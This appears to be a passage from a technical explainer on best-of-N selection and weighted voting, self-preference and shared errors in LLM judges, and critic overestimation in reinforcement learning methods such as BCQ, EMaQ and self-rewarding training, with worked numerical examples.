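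Majority voting fails when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a weaker model answers 10 cents half the time and the correct 5 cents 30% of the time, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return 10 cents. Weighting each vote by a good score can still select the correct answer. Suppose ten samples contain five answers of 10 cents and three of 5 cents, and a verifier gives each correct answer 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3, except for one 10-cent answer that it overrates at 0.9. Best-of-N picks the overrated answer, but weighted voting picks 5 cents, which totals 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 against 0.9 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1 for 10 cents.

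Experiments mostly favour this combination. For a model that writes short solutions, Sareen and colleagues found that weighted voting beat both best-of-N and an unweighted vote once there were at least eight samples. For long reasoning, their paper recommends weighted voting in the main text but best-of-N in an appendix. With SCATR's scores, weighted voting beat best-of-N in all six mathematics comparisons. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME, it raised accuracy from 89.8% to 94.0%, slightly above the 93.3% achieved using confidence. These comparisons don't include an unweighted vote, so some of the improvement may come from voting itself rather than from the scores. REAR's scores, added up for each answer, generally beat majority voting on four mathematics tests when the "preference" was a relevant instruction, but had no advantage when the instruction was unrelated to the task.

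Simple voting requires answers that a program can match, which rules out poems and most computer code. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe a generalisation that avoids exact matching. It measures how similar each candidate is to all the others and returns the one with the highest average similarity. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this reduces to majority voting. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, from 120 pairs for 16 candidates to nearly 2,000 for 63. The method still returns the most typical response, which is correct only if the model usually gets the task right.

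## Self-preference and errors shared by author and judge

A model's most typical answer can be wrong, and a judge built from the same model may not notice. Researchers often discuss this problem under the name self-preference, but the name covers three different effects:

- The judge favours its own outputs over equally good ones by other models. This is self-preference in the strict sense.
- The judge favours familiar outputs, meaning text to which it assigns a high probability, whoever wrote it.
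- The judge misses an error because it learned from the same data as the author, or is the same network, and so has the same false belief.

All three raise the grades a model gives its own outputs, but they affect best-of-N differently. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the score of everything it wrote. If it wrote every candidate, all the scores rise by 0.2 and the same candidate wins. If another model wrote some of the candidates, the bonus can change which one wins. Familiarity and shared errors can change the choice in either case, because two answers from the same policy can differ in how familiar they look and in whether they contain a mistake the judge would also make.

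A uniform bonus can cause problems even when all the candidates come from one policy, since a program may use the winning score to decide whether to answer at all. The bonus may also not be uniform, because a judge that recognises only its most characteristic outputs will favour those, which is much like favouring familiar text.

### What a shared error costs

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and a program keeps sampling answers until a judge accepts one. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers. If it accepts 20% of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

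(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 87%

If the judge instead shares many of the policy's errors and accepts 70% of wrong answers, the chance falls to 66%, barely better than with no judge. This happens even though the judge still accepts correct answers as often as before.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the policy's own accuracy from this figure and call the result the verifier gain. It is 27 points for the first judge and 6 for the second. They recommend it over the judge's ordinary accuracy, and adding a stricter judge to the example shows why:

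| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Verdicts that are right | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few shared errors | 90% | 20% | 86% | 87% |
| Many shared errors | 90% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 68% | 94% |

The last two judges are about equally accurate, but the strict one is far more useful. However, it needs more samples, about three per accepted answer.

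The formula works for a single question but can be misleading for a whole benchmark. If a policy always solves the same 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, sampling again does not help, yet the pooled figures still predict a gain of 27 points. Lu and colleagues compared predicted and actual gains for 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The two correlated well, so the measure seems reliable for comparing judges, though less so for forecasting accuracy.

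### Do models favour their own answers?

Most of the evidence concerns prompted judges, which are ordinary language models given written instructions to grade or compare answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports an influential early experiment in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then chose the better of two unlabelled summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. In a separate test, it had to pick the one it had written.

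When two models compared the same pair of summaries, each tended to favour its own, and they couldn't both be right. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the other GPT model and Llama 2 above 90%, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise their own work. When the researchers labelled each summary with the other author's name, both GPT models switched to the summary that carried their name, but only on one of the two datasets. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

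Reversing the order of the summaries changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%. The researchers averaged over both orders, but without human ratings of the summaries they couldn't tell how much of the self-preference was justified by quality.

Questions with known answers make it possible to check whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of the same seven opponents on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. On mathematics, the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, preferred its own answer in 55% of comparisons. Most of this preference was legitimate, because when exactly one answer was correct and the judge chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still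 chose its own 86% of the time.

That 86% average counts every opponent equally. The rate was 100% against five opponents, most of them much weaker models that probably beat Qwen2.5-72B on very few problems. It was only about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

Chen and colleagues conclude that better problem solvers are better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between the two skills. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every comparison included the judge's own answer and a strong model could do well by always choosing it. Qwen2.5-72B's 92% accuracy as a judge of mathematics is less impressive because the model usually chose its own answer even when that answer was wrong.

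### Comparing one wrong answer with another

A judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier experiments with an added control. When the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse. The difference in the judge's support for these two answers measures how much authorship matters.

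| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. Judges varied widely, and those that were harsher on their own bad answers offset those that were more lenient. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias. The GPT-4 result also weakens the 2024 finding because it uses one of the same news collections, although GPT-5 determined which summaries were worse.

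For someone choosing among one policy's answers, the 90% of apparent self-preference that disappeared matters more than the 10% that remained, because it consists of cases in which the judge backs a bad answer regardless of who wrote it. Such errors can easily change which candidate wins. Roytburg and colleagues have shown that "narcissism" is mostly the wrong name for the problem, but not that a model can safely grade itself.

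Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to check one requirement at a time, such as whether a program would pass a particular test, and counted how often each judge passed work that had failed. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failed program of its own as one from an unrelated model. The ratio was 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much closer to 1 for most of the other judges. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the differences were small and mostly within the range of chance.

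GPT-5's verdicts on programs were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio compares its leniency towards its own work with a low error rate on other models' work. Its own programs also fail in subtler ways than a weaker model's. But when Pombal and colleagues compared it with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12.

Favouritism is one explanation, but a shared error is perhaps a better one for programs. If GPT-5 misreads a task and writes a program to match, it may misread the task again when it predicts what the tests will expect. The comparison uses tests that both models failed, which controls for difficulty but not for this repeated misreading. The results for gpt-oss-120b also suggest a shared error, since it was even more lenient towards GPT-5's programs than towards its own, with a ratio of 9.0. Judges from different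 companies also tended to pass the same failed work, which favouritism towards oneself can't explain.

Some evidence favours self-recognition. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly claimed and 0.72 for its own programs that it failed to recognise. However, a judge may claim a program because it agrees with the program's approach, in which case recognition and shared error would rise together.

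### Familiar text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) attributes the bias to familiarity. Judges in that study gave better ratings to text with lower perplexity (more predictable text), whether or not they had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this tendency alone would produce apparent self-preference.

Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in English and Chinese, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which accounts for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation. Pombal and colleagues found that even among the quarter of programs each judge found most predictable, judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed work.

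These comparisons mostly involve different authors or languages. Answers sampled from one policy differ much less in style, so the effect on best-of-N could be smaller. But the policy's most common mistake is by definition familiar to it, so a preference for familiar text would favor that mistake, which is also the main weakness of ranking by likelihood.

### Would another model judge better?

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The judges reasoned in writing before declaring an answer correct or incorrect. They were least useful for checking their own answers, somewhat more useful for checking answers from other models in their family, and most useful for checking answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong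 answers from other families.

The averages don't quite establish that a judge from another family is better, because the gain also depends on the model that wrote the answers. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points by checking itself, while the same judge could help a weak model far more. Weak models also make mistakes that are easier to spot. A developer who has already chosen a policy needs to know which judge works best on *that policy's* answers, and averages over many different authors can't show this.

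Some of the stronger models had also checked their work without being prompted. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% or 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can find, a second check by the same model will find few more, because the remaining errors are ones its own checking missed.

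A comparison that left out self-checking gives better evidence for shared errors. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers and had lower verifier gain when their own solutions resembled the author's. Judges also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

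A judge other than the author must also be capable enough to find the author's errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked one another's solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. Claude, the weakest judge of the three, could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. GPT-5 found errors in its own solutions more reliably than in Gemini's, so for GPT-5 the difficulty of spotting the errors mattered more than which model had made them.

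### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independent errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, their similarity is about 0.57. (The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option.)

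Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. The researchers calculated similarity from the probabilities that models gave to the multiple-choice options, so writing style did not affect it.

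Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

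Agreement like this weakens a judge that solves the problem itself and accepts answers that match its own. Suppose the judge is wrong on three-quarters of the questions that the author gets wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the author in a third of those cases, it accepts 25% of the author's wrong answers. If it does so in 60% of them, it accepts 45%. A judge that always repeats the author's answer accepts all of the author's wrong answers.

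Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them. Some of this overlap may come from the test questions rather than from a blind spot the models share. Some wrong options tempt any reader, and when the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, mistakes in the answer key will account for a growing share of their recorded errors.

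*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). By this definition, the errors of two uninformed forecasters who always say almost exactly 50% would have a correlation near 1, because both face the same outcomes. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether the models reason alike.

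### The case for the policy's own judge

If the policy is the most capable model available, any outside judge will be weaker, and *Hard2Verify* shows that a weak judge can be very bad at catching a strong author's errors. The policy's own judge may still miss many errors, but outside judges will too.

Writing out reasoning before the verdict may also make the judge less lenient. Chen and colleagues found that, on mathematics, it cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B backed its own wrong answers from 57% to 19%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 71% to 56%. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects once they added their control, with some Qwen models showing *more* self-preference. These findings may be compatible, since reasoning could help a judge reject wrong answers from every model and still leave it somewhat more lenient toward its own. For best-of-N with one policy, the general improvement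 is what matters.

A model's ability to correct an error also depends on whether the error is presented as its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text from outside. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. Adding "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), so the models often had the knowledge they needed. A program that reranks answers may avoid much of the problem by presenting each one in a fresh prompt as somebody else's work.

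A trained critic can also learn to catch errors that a prompted judge shares with the policy. A prompted judge that would itself answer that the ball costs 10 cents will probably accept that answer from the policy. A critic fitted to the policy's returns has been trained on many examples of that answer earning 0, so it can learn to score it low even while the policy continues to write it. The labels come from outside the model, so they can correct its errors, and they are most plentiful for the mistakes this policy makes most often.

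Training helped Sareen and colleagues' model judge its own solutions, and Shan and colleagues' critic predicted its policy's success better than GPT-5 did, but neither group measured whether the author and the judge shared the remaining errors.

A value head could still share errors with its policy, because it reads the policy's hidden states. If these are almost identical for a valid step and a subtly invalid one, a simple head will give both almost the same score, whatever the labels say. Joint training ties the two more closely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual combined loss as

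L = L_policy + c_v × L_value − c_e × L_entropy

where c_v and c_e are fixed weights and the last term encourages variety. When the policy and the value head share a network, every update to one also changes what the other has to work with.

Separate networks can develop matching errors too. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which used simulated robots, describes a loop in which a poor policy leads its critic to overestimate values, and those inaccurate values make the policy worse. If the policy drifts towards actions its critic overrates, as Lin and colleagues warn it can, the critic will be especially unreliable at judging that policy's candidates, even though the two networks share no weights.

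Direct tests of whether value heads share their policies' blind spots are hard to find. Lu and colleagues limit their conclusions to prompted judges, and the other comparisons of self-checking with outside checking also use prompted judges. A suitable experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could freeze a policy, collect correct and incorrect answers to the same problems, and train two small scorers on identical labels. One would use the policy's hidden states, and the other would use those of an equally capable model from a different family, run on the same answers. If both scorers accepted 90% of the correct answers but the policy's own scorer accepted more of the wrong ones, the shared network would be the likely cause.

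## Using the critic's choices as training targets

When a program uses a critic only to choose among its outputs, a bad choice spoils one output and leaves the policy and the critic unchanged. The program may also train on the chosen candidate, using it to set a target for the critic or as an example for the policy to imitate. An error in one choice then affects later ones.

### How one overrated action spreads

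Suppose a robot needs three movements to put a cup on a shelf, and only success at the end earns a reward of 1. For the last movement, the recordings contain a gentle placement that works half the time, but no throws. A throw would always fail, but the critic happens to value it at 0.9.

Q-learning builds its targets from the highest estimate in the next situation. Ignoring discounting, the second movement therefore gets a target of 0.9, and once the critic has learned that value, the first movement gets the same target. Neither step introduces a new error, yet if the robot could also start along a different route that succeeds 70% of the time, it would reject that route, carry on to the shelf and throw the cup.

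Small errors spread in the same way, and they also add up, because every step takes a new maximum. Suppose instead that every action in all three situations leads to success half the time, and that each estimate misses its target by 0.10, upwards or downwards with equal probability. The highest estimates then average:

| Candidates in each maximum | Third movement | Second movement | First movement |
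|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* gives a general formula for this build-up. If δ is the amount by which an estimate falls short of its target, the critic learns the expected value of

sum over future steps i of γ^i (r_i − δ_i)

instead of the expected return. An estimate that is too high has a negative δ, which acts like extra reward. If the chosen action is always 0.05 above its target and γ is 0.99, the excess can grow to 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, in a task where the highest possible return is 1.

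### BCQ and EMaQ

One way to limit the damage is to take the maximum only over actions that resemble the recorded ones. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, did this with Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). It builds each target in four steps:

1. A network that imitates the recordings proposes n actions for the next situation.
2. Another network adjusts each action by at most Φ, in a direction that should raise its score.
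3. Two critics score each adjusted action, and BCQ combines their estimates as λ × (the lower one) + (1 − λ) × (the higher one).
4. The highest combined score, discounted and added to the reward, becomes the target for both critics.

With λ = 0.75, an action the critics value at 0.9 and 0.3 has a combined score of 0.45. An action they value at 0.6 and 0.55 scores 0.56, so it supplies the target even though its highest estimate is much lower.

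The robot also chooses from n adjusted proposals when it acts. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it imitates the recordings. As n and Φ grow, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning. On every simulated robot task tested, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data, though plain imitation did better than BCQ when all the data came from an expert.

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the adjusting network. Their target depends only on N and on μ, a model of the policy that collected the data:

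target = r + γ × average of max[Q(s′,a₁), ..., Q(s′,a_N)], with each a_i sampled from μ

With N = 1, the critic evaluates the data-collecting policy μ. As N grows, the method approaches Q-learning restricted to actions that μ can produce. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that for intermediate values of N, the critic learns the value of picking the best of N sampled actions at every step. This removes the mismatch that affects critics fitted to a policy without this selection step.

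The column of cells shows how quickly N can change the values. The coin-tosser proposes "down" half the time, and a correct critic picks it whenever it appears:

| N | Chance of moving down | Value of the middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.996 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1 |

With exact values, a larger N never makes the resulting program worse, but with learned values it sometimes did when Ghasemipour and colleagues tried N from 5 to 400 on simulated walking and running tasks. Performance rose with N on several sets of recordings but tended to fall on those that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. They attribute the fall to inaccurate value estimates. A small N was often enough. On one running task, choosing among five random actions at each step raised the return from about 0 to about 2,000.

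The source of the candidates mattered as much as their number. EMaQ did much worse when the researchers replaced its model of the recordings with the type BCQ uses, even though the two models performed almost identically when acting alone. Evidently, a model's typical actions are a poor guide to the unusual ones that taking the maximum selects.

EMaQ scored 91 and 94 in two small mazes but 0 in four larger ones. IDQL, which takes no maximum during training, later did much better on mazes from the same collection, though the two methods also differ in ways other than their training targets.

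### Taking the lower of two estimates

The double estimator lets one critic choose and another evaluate, but critics that learn from the same experience, and from each other's targets, often make the same errors. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the double estimator reduced overestimation in simulated robots without eliminating it. The paper therefore proposed clipped double Q-learning, which uses the lower of the two estimates for the policy's next action a′:

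target = r + γ × min[Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)]

In the three-movement example, one critic could choose between two actions, and the training target could then use the lower of two critics' estimates for the chosen action. If the critics' errors are independent, the average estimates fall from 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 to 0.475, 0.45 and 0.425. Taking the lower estimate has no effect if the two critics make identical errors.

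The paper argues that underestimation is the safer error because a policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those estimates don't spread. This is true of an action the policy avoids only because its estimate is too low. But clipping also lowers the estimate of the action the policy chooses, and that error does spread to the estimates for earlier steps, as seen in the falling numbers.

A large candidate set can also cancel the effect of clipping. If the program takes the lower estimate for each candidate and then picks the candidate with the highest result, as EMaQ does, the same independent errors of 0.10 make the winner's estimate 0.01 too low on average with two candidates, 0.04 too high with four and 0.10 too high with 16. This happens because both critics nearly always overestimate at least one of the 16 candidates.

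Jiang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks*, reduce the underestimation with a shortlist. To train critic A, they take the K actions that critic B rates highest and let A choose one of them. The target uses B's estimate of that action, capped at A's highest estimate for any action. For example:

| Action | Critic A | Critic B |
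|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With K = 4, A chooses action 3, and the target uses 0.4. With K = 2, A can choose only between actions 1 and 2, and the target uses 0.7. With K = 1, B in effect both chooses and evaluates action 1, and the target uses 0.8. Jiang and colleagues prove that underestimation shrinks as K decreases, but overestimation may return. Reducing K therefore has the opposite effect from reducing N in EMaQ, because a shorter list keeps only actions that B already rates highly, while a smaller random sample makes the maximum less likely to fall on an overestimated value.

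Clipping can also influence which action enters the target. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) move the policy's action a short distance in the direction that raises the lower of two critics' estimates. The method therefore looks for nearby actions that both critics rate well.

### What practice can correct

A robot that is still practising can discover that throwing the cup doesn't work. Each failed throw earns 0 and, with a step size of 0.1, lowers the estimated value of throwing by 10%. After six failures the estimate has dropped from 0.9 to 0.48, below the 0.5 estimated for placing the cup gently, so the robot stops throwing. The estimates for the earlier movements then fall too, as the critic recomputes their targets.

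*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes training on the maximum estimated value as optimistic exploration followed by correction. An agent learning from fixed recordings can't try the actions it overestimates and correct its estimates, so the method leaves the maximum out of training and chooses actions by value only at deployment.

To test how much this matters, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two programs at the same time, using the same algorithm and data. One chose the actions, and the other, the observer, only learned from the results. The observer performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates became unstable while the acting program's stayed steady. The data included results for the actions that the acting program overrated, but not necessarily for those that the observer overrated.

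Practice only partly corrects the critic's errors, however. It corrects an overrated action only after the robot has tried it, perhaps breaking several cups, and a robot that always takes the highest-rated action may never try one that it underrates. New errors can also appear as quickly as experience removes the old ones. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* found clear overestimation in a standard algorithm that practised for a million steps.

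### Best-of-N during online training

Several recent methods use best-of-N both to choose actions and to compute training targets while the robot practises. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) applies it to sequences of five actions, called chunks. Its method, Q-chunking, samples N chunks from a policy that imitates the recordings, and the robot executes the one with the highest Q-value. The target for a chunk is the reward collected over its five steps plus the discounted value of the best of N chunks in the situation that follows.

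Each update therefore carries information about a reward back five steps. The program also takes one maximum where a single-action method takes five, so the bias has fewer chances to accumulate. Ordinary five-step targets speed up learning too, but they credit the first action with rewards that may depend on what an older policy did next. A critic that scores the whole chunk avoids this problem, at least when the recorded actions weren't reactions to chance events within the chunk.

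Li, Zhou and Levine trained each method for a million steps on recordings, followed by another million steps of practice. All four methods below act by choosing among candidates, so the table separates the effect of the target from the effect of chunking. The figures are average success rates on 25 simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Actions scored | Next value in the target | Before practice | After practice |
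|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | IQL's expectile | 36% | 47% |
| One at a time | Best of N | 51% | 63% |
| Chunks of five | IQL's expectile | 39% | 59% |
| Chunks of five | Best of N | 52% | 86% |

Using the chosen candidate in the target helped in every comparison. With best-of-N targets, action chunks made almost no difference before practice but a large difference afterwards, which suggests that they mainly improve exploration. A robot choosing single actions often paused early in training, while one executing chunks moved more smoothly and reached a wider range of positions. Best-of-N wasn't essential, though, since a version that trained a separate policy to maximise the critic's score also reached 86%.

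*EXPO* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different limitation, which is that the best action may not be among the candidates. A large diffusion policy proposes N actions, and a small second policy shifts each one slightly towards a higher critic score. EXPO then picks the action with the highest critic score from the 2N original and shifted actions, again both for acting and in the training target. On average across 12 simulated tasks, earlier methods needed up to two or three times as much practice as EXPO.

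Dong and colleagues also tested a version that chose the best action only when acting and used one random candidate in the training target. It learned much more slowly on two robot-arm tasks, because the critic's estimates then left out most of the benefit of later choices. The full method needs more computation, because the program has to generate and score many candidates for every training example.

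### When the candidates grow alike

EXPO trains its large policy to imitate the robot's experience rather than to maximise the critic's score directly. That experience increasingly consists of actions the critic picked. This kind of training can narrow the range of actions a policy proposes.

Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, argue that this narrowing weakens selection, because a fixed number of candidates become more alike as the policy concentrates on a few actions. The critic's scores for them then move closer together, and picking the best brings little gain. Ding and colleagues propose measuring the effect by subtracting the average score from the highest, which is the "apparent advantage" in the MolmoAct2 test. Their only evidence is a picture that maps sampled actions for one simulated runner at several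 stages of training, in which good and bad actions become harder to separate. The paper doesn't report how the score gap changed over time.

The gap could also stay large in the worst case, when the critic chooses almost entirely by its own errors. In the earlier Gaussian example with 16 candidates, half of the winner's apparent gain of 2.50 was real. If the standard deviation of the true values shrinks from 1 to 0.1 while the spread of the errors stays the same, the apparent gain is still about 1.8, but the true gain is below 0.02. A program that trains on those choices learns the critic's errors. If similar candidates also receive similar errors, both gains shrink together and the gap is a better warning.

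Less variety among the candidates is fine once the policy has settled on the best action, because choosing among them can't improve on it. But the policy may settle too early, before it has found that action.

Ding and colleagues use the critic to guide the policy rather than to select among its outputs. During training, the critic's gradient steers the last few steps in which the diffusion policy forms an action, and the policy learns to imitate the result. Their method had the highest return on all five simulated tasks, including 14,369 on a running task, where the best earlier method had 11,386. They also changed how the critic learned, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping selection.

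Ha, Lee and Park (2026), in *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows*, add a refinement step to the selection. The critic picks one candidate action and a second network adjusts it, so the robot can use an action that wasn't among the candidates. Refinement helped even with a single candidate, and choosing among several improved results further. After 500,000 steps of practice, the method succeeded on 91% of attempts across 50 simulated tasks.

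### Language models that learn from their own selections

Language-model developers often repeat a similar cycle, known as expert iteration, in which the model generates several answers to each question, a judge or checking program selects some, and the model is trained to imitate the selected answers. AlphaMath, for example, was trained on its own correct solutions for three rounds.

A simple calculation shows why the judge matters so much. Suppose the model learns to reproduce exactly the mixture of answers that the judge accepts. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

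(share of correct answers accepted) / (share of wrong answers accepted)

A model that starts out 60% correct on a question would change as follows:

| Judge accepts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of correct answers, no wrong ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% of correct answers, 70% of wrong ones | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 60% of correct answers, 90% of wrong ones | 50% | 40% | 31% |

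A lenient critic still improves the model if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A critic that scores the model's most common mistake above the correct answer makes the model worse every round. Repeated rounds can also move a policy further than the limit for a single round of best-of-N. One round of imitating the best of four answers can make an output at most four times as likely, but three rounds can make it up to 64 times as likely.

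In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own outputs. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a typical round. The model writes four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for each prompt become a training pair. DPO then makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the other one. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the same cycle to individual reasoning steps. Each new model learns from pairs that the previous model wrote and scored, much as a bootstrapped critic learns from its own earlier estimates.

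Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta introduced self-rewarding training in 2024, using a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its answers also became more than twice as long. Another language model judged the comparisons, and such judges tend to score long answers higher, so some of the gain may come from length rather than better content.

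Self-rewarding training can also run out of useful comparisons, because the model learns little from two almost equally good answers. In the 5,000-prompt experiment, 26% to 41% of prompts produced no pair, apparently because all four answers received the same score. The share didn't rise steadily over three rounds, so this test shows no sign that the answers were becoming harder to separate.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) keeps the two answers in a pair distinct by taking the rejected one from the original model. It also trains a temporary "future" model on the current pairs and uses that model's best answer as the preferred one when it scores higher than the current model's. Two rounds of this approach gave better results than four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training. But the preferences still depend on the model's own judgement, so making the answers more distinct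 doesn't correct a mistaken preference.

An outside check breaks the loop if its result doesn't depend on the model's own estimates. If the answer key lists the ball's price as 5 cents, an answer of 10 cents is wrong however confident the model is. Likewise, a thrown cup can miss the shelf however highly the critic rated the throw. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on explanations it had written, keeping only those that led to the right answer. The model reached 72.5% accuracy on commonsense questions, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer without explanations.

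Even a reliable check can miss flaws it doesn't test for. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half of a set of five-option questions and guesses on the rest, and only its answers are checked. On average, a fifth of the guesses are right, so one in six of the explanations that pass is unsound, and the model learns to imitate those too. A check also provides no training examples for questions the model never gets right.

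Checking outputs for correctness doesn't prevent overfitting to a fixed set of problems either. Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that repeated rounds of training a model on its own correct solutions kept improving its mathematics, with diminishing returns. In programming, where tests checked each solution, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse.

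## Safeguards against choosing overrated candidates

Answer keys and real attempts can correct a critic during training, but a robot or chatbot in use often has only the critic's scores. Engineers can limit the damage from overrated candidates by lowering uncertain scores, selecting less strongly, or checking the winner another way. In a hypothetical case, a robot has proposed five ways of putting a cup on a shelf, and three critics have scored each one.

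| Candidate | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Average | Disagreement | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary placement | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 60% |
| B: slow placement | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 65% |
| C: sliding the cup in | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 80% |
| D: hurried placement | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 45% |
| E: throwing the cup | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0% |

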